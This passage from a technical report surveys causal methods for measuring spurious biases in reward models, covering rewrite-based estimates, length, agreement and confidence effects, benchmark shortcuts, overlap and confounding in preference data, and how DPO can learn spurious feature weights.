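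We can calculate all three estimates from this table. The naive method compares the two groups of originals and gives 0.0141. A single rewrite gives 0.0291 for the short answers and 0.0085 for the long ones, or 0.0188 on average. RATE gives 0.0041 for the short answers and practically zero for the long ones, or 0.0020 on average, about a seventh of the naive estimate. Eight answers are far too few to measure ArmoRM's length bias, but they show how large the side effects of rewriting can be. Rewriting the short answers twice raised their average score by 0.025, even though the final versions were short again.

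### When do the side effects cancel?

The method rests on two assumptions. Reber and colleagues divide an answer into the target attribute w, features z that rewriting leaves alone (such as the topic), and features ξ that rewriting may alter (such as punctuation and word choice). They first assume that the altered features make a separate contribution to the score:

R = R₁(x, w, z) + R₂(x, ξ).

They also assume that every rewrite, in either direction, draws ξ from the same distribution. The expected value of R₂ is then the same for both rewrites, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves R₁(x, 1, z) − R₁(x, 0, z), the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions RATE is right on average, and that its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

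The first assumption fails if tidy formatting helps long answers more than short ones. The second fails if the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite, as in one published sample. When asked to make an answer about a criminal justice degree sound negative, GPT-4o changed what the degree is "able to" do into what it is "unable to" do. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. RATE attributes the whole 0.070 difference to sentiment, but the negative version had also become false. Similarly, GPT-4o may add facts whenever it lengthens an answer and drop them whenever it shortens one, and rewriting twice would not cancel that.

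Reber and colleagues accept that the rewrite instruction partly defines the attribute, since "more helpful" can mean several things. They recommend reading samples of the rewrites and revising the instruction until it works. When an answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, and models with safety training tended not to make text less helpful when instructed to. Both rounds of rewriting cost only about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

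One test of RATE used a sentiment classifier as the reward model so that the right answer would be fairly certain. The classifier is accurate, so the length of a film review should have almost no effect on its score. Across samples of about 9,000 reviews each, the share of positive reviews that were long gradually rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The naive estimate of the length effect became large, but RATE's stayed close to zero.

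A similar test measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while making helpful answers increasingly complex. A single rewrite also gave fairly steady estimates, though RATE's were steadier. It therefore seems that the first rewrite deals with most of the correlation in the data and the second mainly corrects for the rewriter's habits.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three published reward models and four attributes: length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment. The naive method overstated the length bias of the first model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. The developers of the second, OffsetBias, had set out to remove several biases from FsfairX, and RATE confirmed that the length bias was gone. But OffsetBias gave complex answers lower scores, which its developers had not intended. The third, ArmoRM, had little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

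### Length in current reward models

Those three models date from 2024. Fein and colleagues tested four newer ones and an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. In the test with school mathematics questions, each reward model had to score a correct answer above an incorrect one. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words. The correct answers averaged 171 words in their concise form and 477 after a language model expanded them.

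| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa's accuracy was no better than chance when the two answers were about equally long, so its 83.7% accuracy probably has little to do with mathematics. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was longer. Early studies of RLHF found that reward models favour long answers, but that finding doesn't hold for these newer models on this kind of question.

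Fein and colleagues used a single rewrite, without RATE's correction. The correction may matter less here than it did for the forum posts, because the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote both the concise answers and the expansions. But the instruction asked for more explanation and extra context, so the edit changed the content as well as the length. If the expansions contained mistakes or irrelevant material, some of the lower scores were justified. The result is best read as a penalty for verbose explanations of correct answers.

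Correlation alone would have suggested that length raises Skywork-Llama-8B's scores. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, its scores have a rank correlation of 0.27 with length, but lengthening correct mathematics answers made it more likely to rank them below wrong ones. These results come from different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Both would follow if the longer answers in the benchmark tend to be better for other reasons. Fein and colleagues also had the five models score 64 candidate answers to each of several hundred everyday prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

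### Agreement and confidence

To measure whether reward models favour agreement, Fein and colleagues edited the user's message instead of the answer. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct option, then added the user's own suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases:

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
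|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The column for correct suggestions is a control. Each model had already picked the correct option without a suggestion, so a correct suggestion should have left its accuracy at 100%. DeBERTa's fell to 60%, which suggests that any change to the prompt disturbs its scores and that its 63% is not a clean measure of deference. AllenAI-Llama-8B looks much more like a model that defers to the user. It almost always kept the right answer when the user agreed with it, but switched to a wrong one more than half the time when the user disagreed.

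Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias by deleting a single direction from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without causing other harm, such as reducing agreement with correct ones. Agreement is hard to separate from answer quality because agreeing with a user who is right is a sign of a good answer.

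Confidence is easier to edit because it doesn't take a language model to rewrite the answer. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a fixed answer. When they hedged only the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. A reward model may reasonably score a direct correct answer above a hedged one, but these models often scored a hedged correct answer below an unhedged wrong one.

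When both versions of the answer were wrong, the models still usually gave the confident one a higher score. On one set of mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time.

### Formatting

Formatting should be the easiest of these features to test, because a program can remove bold type or join paragraphs without changing any words. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats a preference for many paragraphs as a separate bias from a preference for length, and measures it by counting paragraph breaks. But neither Reber and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues changed formatting by itself. In their results, the best hint of a formatting effect is that ArmoRM scored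 short forum answers higher after GPT-4o rewrote them twice, but the rewrites changed the wording as well as the layout.

Fein and colleagues isolated one aspect of presentation, the order of a question's answer options. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24.3 percentage points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the difference was zero, so a presentation effect measured on one kind of task may not apply to another.

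They also found that all five reward models' scores correlate with how closely a text resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, with some between 0.2 and 0.4. This is only an association, since texts that resemble a model's writing could also differ in quality, but it is another reason to worry about rewrites that replace a person's style with GPT-4o's.

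### Shortcuts in a benchmark

All these experiments begin with a feature that somebody already suspects. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such features. Its procedure for finding and testing shortcuts in text classifiers has four steps.

1. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "more than 300 words". It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
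2. A statistical test checks whether the pattern occurs more often with one label than with the others. The association must appear again in data held back from the first test.
3. A screening step looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label it usually accompanies is wrong, and checks whether a trained classifier predicts that label too often.
4. GPT-4o edits the text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and the procedure measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

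Only the editing in step 4 is a causal check. The statistical test finds associations in the data, and the screening finds associations in the classifier's behaviour.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran all four steps on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns associated with the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. They trained both models on the same dataset, so finding a shortcut in the data is not enough to tell whether a given model uses it.

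The pattern with the strongest association, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, failed the causal check for both models. That check used only 27 distinct examples, so it could have missed a real effect. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label, but the edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

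Ravuru and Srivastava then applied the first two steps, without the causal check, to RewardBench 2. They used no reward model, so the results describe the benchmark's labels. In the table, an odds ratio of 6 means the odds of the stated outcome are six times as high for answers with the pattern as for answers without it.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Outcome it predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
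| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Refusal of a request involving personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Answer much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

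In the remaining part, which tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical test.

Some of these patterns may not be spurious. Whoever wrote the safety questions probably wanted to reward refusals to reveal personal information, so the largest odds ratio in the table is weak evidence of a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly found that words like "superb" and "terrible" strongly predicted the labels of film reviews, but removing them while keeping the overall sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions.

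The length patterns are more worrying. Ravuru and Srivastava link the result for Ties to the length correlation that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, but the direction is reversed, because the longer answers here are more often rejected. A reward model that penalised length for no good reason would gain accuracy on the Focus questions, so a high benchmark score could hide the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found.

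### Is the bias in the labels or in the model?

A reward model that favours length may have learned its raters' preference for length, or it may be using length as a proxy for something else they liked. Editing the model's input can't show which explanation is correct.

*BiasReducer* (2026) tries to separate the model's preference from the raters' with a test set called Arena-StyleConflict. The set comes from a large collection of users' votes between two chatbot answers. It includes only pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher in these pairs can't be copying the raters' choices.

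Selecting pairs by their votes also introduces a bias, however. Suppose the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. The shorter answer then wins 340 votes, 270 because it is better and 70 by mistake. A perfect reward model would agree with only 79% of the votes in those 340 pairs, compared with 95% in the 660 pairs that the longer answer won, so it would appear to favour length even though it doesn't.

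An edited pair doesn't have this problem, because nobody selects it by its votes. Researchers could take the longer answer from each Arena-StyleConflict pair, remove its formatting or padding, and score it again. If the score rose or stayed the same, something other than the removed formatting or padding must have caused the model's original mistake.

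## Why does collecting more comparisons not remove the problem?

Collecting more data corrects errors that come from chance. If long answers happened to win too often in a small sample, a larger sample will correct this. But if long answers keep winning because knowledgeable writers produce answers that are both long and accurate, every new batch of comparisons will contain the same correlation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use causal inference to establish when a set of comparisons is enough to predict how people would judge answers they haven't seen.

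### What the comparisons must satisfy

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a comparison as a small medical trial. The treatment is the prompt x and the answers y and y′, and the outcome is the label. L(x; y, y′) is the label a person would give on seeing that prompt and those answers, 1 if they choose y and 0 if they choose y′. The aim is to know its average, E[L(x; y, y′)], for any prompt and any two answers. The data contain only X, Y, Y′ and L, the prompts and answers that people actually saw and the labels they gave. These data are enough to determine the average if three assumptions all hold.

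- Consistency, L = L(X; Y, Y′), means that the recorded label is the person's judgement of the recorded pair. It fails if, for example, people favour the answer on the left and the record omits the order.
- No unobserved confounding, L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′), means that what people would prefer is statistically independent of what they saw. It fails when people write their own prompts, as with the medical experts who ask about niche topics and also like technical answers.
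- Overlap, 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1 for all x, y and y′, means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. No dataset of texts comes close to covering them all, and usually only one person judges each pair.

Under these assumptions,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The right-hand side is the share of people who chose y among those who saw this pair, which anyone can calculate with enough data. Without confounding, the people who saw the pair have the same preferences on average as everyone else, so their average potential label equals the average for the whole population. Overlap guarantees that some people saw the pair, and consistency means that their potential labels are the recorded labels.

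If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between the two answers is σ⁻¹(E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]), the log-odds of the observed win rate. Choices depend only on this difference, so each answer's own reward remains unknown.

### Features instead of texts

Nobody can collect judgements of every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar weaken the overlap assumption. They suppose that a text affects the reward only through a limited number of features. Some belong to the prompt, such as its topic, and others to the answer in the context of the prompt, such as its correctness or length. If z_x denotes the prompt's features and z the answer's, this assumption, called latent sufficiency, is

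R(x, y) = R(z_x, z).

Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of features:

0 < P(Z_x = z_x, Z = z, Z′ = z′) < 1.

Two pairs of texts with the same features now have the same expected label. The earlier proof therefore still holds when features replace texts, and a reward model can score a new answer using people's judgements of old answers with similar features.

This again requires a complete list of causes. A model can instead learn the features itself, but then it may pick up spurious ones.

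Even with the right list, ordinary data may barely satisfy the weaker overlap condition, or fail it. Professional questions tend to get few informal answers, and few complete answers are short, because completeness usually requires some elaboration. If every complete answer were long and every incomplete one short, no number of comparisons could separate a preference for completeness from a preference for length. A strong but imperfect correlation is a less severe problem, because some comparisons can separate the two preferences, though they are rare.

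### Two features that rise together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculate how rare they are in a simple case. The reward is αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are two features and α is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. The differences in these features between the two answers, δ₁ and δ₂, are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. People always choose the answer with the higher reward.

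If one answer is better in both features, it wins whatever α is, so the label reveals nothing about α. Only pairs in which each answer is better in one feature are informative. Their share is

P(δ₁ and δ₂ have opposite signs) = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

This is 50% when the features are uncorrelated, about 30% when ρ is 0.6 and about 14% when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is 1 it is zero, and overlap fails.

A badly wrong reward model can therefore look accurate. Suppose the true α is 0.25, so z₂ matters three times as much as z₁, but the model scores z₁ alone. With ρ at 0.9, we calculate that it still picks the right answer in 89% of pairs. All its mistakes fall in the 14% of pairs where the two features conflict, and it gets only a quarter of those pairs right.

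To test the effect on a real reward model, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and answers with scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They took truthfulness as z₁ and instruction-following as z₂, set α to 0.25, and used the formula to choose the winner of each pair. They trained the reward model, a small network on top of fixed representations from Llama-3-8B, on the texts and winners but not the scores. For each training set, they selected 15,000 pairs that gave a chosen correlation between the two differences. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and the other contained only pairs in which the features conflict, so its correlation was −0.8.

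| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs, by the formula | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on data like the training data but by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the damage. Conflicting pairs are also inherently harder, because the two differences partly cancel and leave the answers closer in reward. This probably explains why accuracy was lower on them even without any correlation in training. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so ordinary data resemble the 0.6 row.

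Both features in this experiment affect the label, so neither is spurious. The reward model weighted them incorrectly relative to each other, so overlap matters even when a developer has excluded every irrelevant feature.

More comparisons would help. When features have a correlation of 0.9, a developer needs about 3.5 times as many pairs to get the same number of conflicting ones as when the features are uncorrelated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem because unlimited data would still identify the weights. Selecting or building conflicting pairs would be more efficient, though, than collecting more comparisons and hoping that enough of them conflict.

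### When users write their own prompts

A second experiment removed overlap completely. In one part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, people asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In another part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, and the dataset records the less harmful answer as preferred. The rater's objective, C, therefore affects both the prompt and the judgement, which makes it a confounder. Other researchers had added synthetic labels so that each pair also has one for the other objective.

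Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the prompt matched the objective, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. They gave the reward model the objective, so the confounder was observed. The independence assumption then only has to hold among people with the same objective, L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′) | C. But overlap must also hold within each group, and at 100% it fails because no one judging helpfulness sees a prompt meant to provoke harm.

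The experiment compared three designs, each trained on 30,000 examples. The base model takes the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model first turns the text into a shared representation without taking the objective as input, then scores that representation with a separate small network for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. This is meant to remove traces of the prompt type that the model might otherwise treat as a cause of approval.

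The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs in which the objective did not match the type of prompt.

| Matching prompts in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model did best as long as the training data contained some mismatched examples. When there were none, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched pairs, not far above chance, and the adversarial model did slightly worse than the other two. It was still the best on matching pairs, at 68.4%, so a developer who tested only on those would have chosen it. Including 10% mismatched examples in the training data raised its accuracy on mismatched pairs by 5.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the base model. A better design can help a model learn more from a few mismatched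 examples, but only if the training data contains some.

Unlike the experiment's data, real datasets rarely record what a rater was trying to judge, which makes the problem harder in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their reasons or inferring their objectives from other information. They also recommend collecting comparisons between answers that differ in one chosen feature, because changing the model's architecture can't make up for missing data.

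### Training a policy without a separate reward model

The other main theoretical result concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method from 2023 that trains the policy on the comparisons directly. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, set out how it follows from ordinary RLHF. In RLHF the optimal policy π* multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that formula for the reward gives

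r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))).

In DPO, the policy serves as its own reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. With β = 1, a policy that doubles the probability of one answer and leaves the other's unchanged predicts that people will choose the first two-thirds of the time. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning stage, but its loss contains no more information about why people chose an answer than the reward-model loss does.

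### Two routes to a spurious weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO for log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ is a list of the answer's features and θ a list of weights. If w is the change in the weights since the start of training, and d is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, the loss is −log σ(β w · d). With β = 1 and starting weights of zero, this is also the loss of a linear reward model, so the analysis covers both.

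The average gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

−β E[(1 − σ(β w · d)) d].

At the start of training, w is zero and σ(0) is 1/2, so the gradient is −(β/2)μ, where μ = E[d] is the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. If chosen answers are longer on average, the first step puts positive weight on length.

Later steps could undo this, so Moya and colleagues ask where the weights settle. They assume that β w · d stays small, which allows them to replace 1 − σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 − z/4. The gradient is then zero when

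S w = (2/β) μ, where S = E[d dᵀ].

For one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, these are two equations with two unknowns. S_cc and S_ss are the average squared differences in the two features, and S_cs is the average product of the differences. The solution for the spurious weight is

w_s = (2/β) · (S_cc μ_s − S_cs μ_c) / (S_cc S_ss − S_cs²).

Moya and colleagues call the term with μ_s mean spurious bias. It arises when chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average than rejected answers do. The term with S_cs is leakage through correlation, which can produce a spurious weight even when chosen and rejected answers have equal amounts of the feature on average. They prove that w_s is nonzero if either μ_s or S_cs is nonzero, unless the two terms cancel exactly.

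*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) describes a practical case of mean spurious bias. To train a model to answer questions about new documents, developers sometimes use a reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In one of the paper's datasets, about two thirds of the model's answers agreed with the reference on the facts, so those pairs differed only in style. Ordinary DPO lowered the probability of correct answers along with wrong ones and did not improve accuracy. Generating more pairs in the same way could not help, because the chosen answer would always have the reference style.

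Their remedy is to reverse the preference in the pairs that differ only in style and weight those pairs so that the pressure on style totals zero. For instance, with two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, since 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This balance is exact only at the start of training and assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair.

Leakage is easier to misread. If accurate answers tend to be long, S_cs and μ_c are both positive, so the leakage term in the formula is negative. If long answers are more accurate but win no more often than short ones, the fitted policy gives length a negative weight. That may be right, because if accuracy helps an answer win and long answers still win no more often, raters may well dislike their length.

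### Can unlimited data be enough?

Moya and colleagues derive their formula for the average over every comparison the source could produce, so it describes training on unlimited data. They conclude that even then the best fit generally relies on spurious features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, by contrast, prove that unlimited data identify people's preferences if there is overlap and no confounding. The two results can be reconciled through the exception for exact cancellation.

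Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model and care only about accuracy, with a true weight v. If one answer is more accurate by δ_c and longer by δ_s, people choose it with probability σ(vδ_c). On average, the chosen answer is then longer than the rejected one by (2σ(vδ_c) − 1)δ_s, which is close to ½vδ_cδ_s when δ_c is small. Averaging over all pairs gives μ_s ≈ ½vS_cs, and by the same reasoning μ_c ≈ ½vS_cc. When we substitute both into the formula for w_s, its two terms cancel.

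Moya and colleagues set such cases aside because they would almost never occur if μ and S took arbitrary values. But μ and S come from the same pairs and labels, and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and ignore length produce the cancellation automatically. The result also holds for large leads. With these labels, DPO on a log-linear policy is a correctly specified logistic regression, so with unlimited data it gives length a weight of exactly zero, provided the features aren't perfectly correlated.

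An artificial dataset shows what can go wrong. In half of the pairs, one answer is one point more accurate than the other, and the more accurate answer is also longer 90% of the time. In the other half, the gap is three points, and the more accurate answer is longer only half the time. Every combination occurs, so there is overlap. We can calculate the weights that a linear model with β = 1 would learn from unlimited data under different assumptions.

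| How the rater chooses | How the weights are calculated | Weight per point of accuracy | Weight on being longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one unit of reward per point of accuracy | Exactly | 1.00 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry, one unit of reward per point of accuracy | Straight-line approximation | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Picks the more accurate answer 90% of the time, whatever the gap | Exactly | 0.93 | 0.62 |

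The rater ignores length in every row, yet in the last row the model still predicts that the longer of two equally accurate answers will win 65% of the time. More data would not change this, because a linear model has to give a three-point gap in accuracy three times the lead of a one-point gap, while this rater treats the two gaps alike. The model therefore predicts too few wins for the more accurate answer when the gap is small. In those pairs the more accurate answer is usually also longer, so a positive weight on length improves the fit.

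Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's identification result still holds for this rater. A table of the win rates would show that the more accurate answer wins 90% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter. Their proof is about such a table and makes no assumption about the form of the reward, while a linear model compresses the table into two numbers. So unlimited data are enough to find what people prefer, but a model of the wrong form can still learn something else from the same data.

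### Staying close to the start

The 0.12 in the table comes from the approximation, which is accurate only while β w · d is small. Moya and colleagues put its error below 0.02 when β w · d is at most 1, and below 0.12 when it is at most 2. In simulations where they drew the feature differences directly, without a model of the rater, β w · d stayed below 1 and the spurious weights approached the formula's prediction. When the labels came from a Bradley–Terry rater who used only the causal features, β w · d grew past 1. The spurious weights overshot the prediction and then drifted down, but were still above it when training stopped.

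That pattern fits the exact analysis, in which the first steps put weight on anything that chosen answers have more of and later steps gradually remove what isn't needed. A policy may therefore keep a spurious weight because training ended before the labels could correct it. Longer training could then help more than further data.

Moya and colleagues call a feature "spurious" if it should not guide the policy, even if it influences raters. Some of their other simulated raters respond to such features. Under this report's definition, those features are causes of approval, so a reward model that learns them describes the raters correctly.

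### What the model cannot express

Gopalan and colleagues prove that with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO recovers the true reward if some available policy can express it. Otherwise, DPO converges to the closest reward that an available policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number t gives them probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People prefer the first, so training raises t. With β = 1, t settles near 1, and the probability of the second answer, which is the best, falls from 33% to 9%. The average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85, even though every label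 is sound. If people had mostly compared the second and third answers, training would have lowered t and the policy would have favoured the second answer.

Limits on the size of the weights can have a similar effect. In one linear test by Moya and colleagues, the labels depended only on causal features. Yet accuracy on data with the spurious correlation reversed stayed just below chance as the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 comparisons. The test kept the weights within a distance of 1 of their starting point. Suppose the true weight on one causal feature is 3, and a spurious feature has a correlation of 0.75 with it. If both are normally distributed, the best weights within that limit are about 0.9 and 0.4. The model cannot put enough weight on the cause, so it partly compensates by putting weight on the correlate. The limit may therefore account for part of the failure.

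Moya and colleagues separate two parts of the error on new data. The estimation part comes from having a finite sample and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The shift part comes from the weights that unlimited data would give, so it doesn't depend on n. To a first approximation, a change in the spurious feature alters the DPO objective by

(β/2) · w_s · (μ_s in new data − μ_s in training data).

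A spurious weight therefore does no harm while the correlation lasts, and a developer may not notice it until the policy meets different data.

### What the model cannot measure

A neural network can represent far more functions than a linear model, but it may still be unable to measure the cause accurately. Moya and colleagues trained networks on comparisons that depended on a hidden quality. The input mixed causal features (noise level 1.0) with a shortcut that tracked quality much more closely (noise level 0.15). On data where the shortcut's correlation with quality was reversed, accuracy was only about 25% and did not recover as the training set grew to 128,000 pairs.

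Relying on the shortcut was reasonable in this case, because the labels depended on the hidden quality and the shortcut was the best available measure of it in the training data. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's terms, the features the network could recover were not sufficient, because the causal ones among them did not contain everything that determined the reward.

The earlier example of a rater who judges only accuracy has the same structure. The weights there, 1.4 on an imperfect signal of accuracy and 2.2 on length, are the best fit to unlimited data, so more comparisons from the same source would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise. Reward models for text probably often have this problem, because they can measure length far better than accuracy.

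## How does a preference query that changes one feature work?

A designer can separate features that usually occur together by building interventional queries, which change only one of them at a time. To find out whether raters like length for its own sake, a designer would

1. list the features that might affect the judgement, such as accuracy, length and confidence of tone;
2. take an answer and write a second version that differs only in length, for instance by padding it with sentences that add no information;
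3. keep the other features equal within each pair, vary them at random from one pair to the next, and randomise which version appears on the left;
4. give each pair to a randomly chosen rater and ask which version is better;
5. count how often the longer version wins.

If length has no effect, the longer version should win about half the time. Because the raters are assigned at random, their expertise no longer determines who sees the technical answers.

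The list in step 1 is the hardest part to check, because an experiment can't test a feature that nobody thought of. The reasons people give for their preferences are one place to look for missing features. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts preferences into 21 categories. When 50 raters compared chatbot answers and chose among possible reasons, they picked "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time.

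But people may not mention everything that influences them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with the ratings they give. Length was most strongly associated with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. This is only an association, but it is a good reason to put length on the list.

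### What the average effect averages over

Political scientists face a similar problem when they study which traits win votes, because real candidates differ in many ways at once. They use conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented profiles with randomly varied attributes. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, showed each of 311 people six pairs of presidential candidates. Every candidate had random values for eight attributes, including religion, income, profession and military service.

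Their measure of an attribute's influence is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For income it is

AMCE = average over a and b of [P(chosen | rich, a, b) − P(chosen | poor, a, b)],

where a stands for the candidate's other attributes and b for all the attributes of the opponent. In words, take a rich candidate and an opponent, and find the probability that people choose the rich candidate. Make that candidate poor without changing anything else, and subtract the new probability. Repeat this for every combination of the other attributes, then average the results, weighting each combination by how often it occurs. If the experiment draws every attribute independently, the difference between the win rates of rich and poor candidates estimates this average.

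Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt the AMCE to pairs of answers:

AMCE_k = average over z of E[L(feature k in one answer only; other features equal to z in both)],

where L is 1 if the answer with feature k wins. This is the win rate from the five steps above, so a feature with no effect scores 0.5 instead of 0. The analyst decides how much weight each combination z gets.

How the tasks are weighted when averaging can change the conclusion. Suppose the longer of two otherwise identical answers wins 30% of the time when the task is a summary and 70% when it is a story. With equal weights the average is 50%, so length seems irrelevant even though it matters in both tasks. If 80% of the prompts ask for summaries, the average is 38%. A reward model that predicted either average for every prompt would be wrong about both tasks.

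Hainmueller and colleagues also assume that people's choices don't depend on earlier pairs or on the order of the two profiles. Researchers can check this by comparing early choices with later ones, and left-hand profiles with right-hand ones. Overlap is a stricter limit. In a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded profiles such as a doctor without a college education because people couldn't judge them meaningfully, so researchers can't tell from the data how people would react to such profiles. Some combinations of text features are just as unrealistic, such as a complete legal brief ten words long.

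A study that changes only one attribute has another weakness. Hainmueller and colleagues mention a survey in which two versions of a question about immigrants differed only in whether it described their skills as "low" or "high". Any difference in responses must come from that word, but people may react differently when they have to weigh several things at once. Similarly, a rater who sees two answers that differ only in padding will probably notice the padding and may mark it down, but might reward length when the answers also differ in content.

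### What it costs

With n independent answers, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n. A 60–40 preference is two standard errors from an even split when 0.1 = 2 × 0.5/√n, or n = 100. This is a bare minimum, because if the true rate is 60%, about half of all studies this size will observe a lower rate and miss the effect. A study needs about 200 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference, and four times as many for a 55–45 preference.

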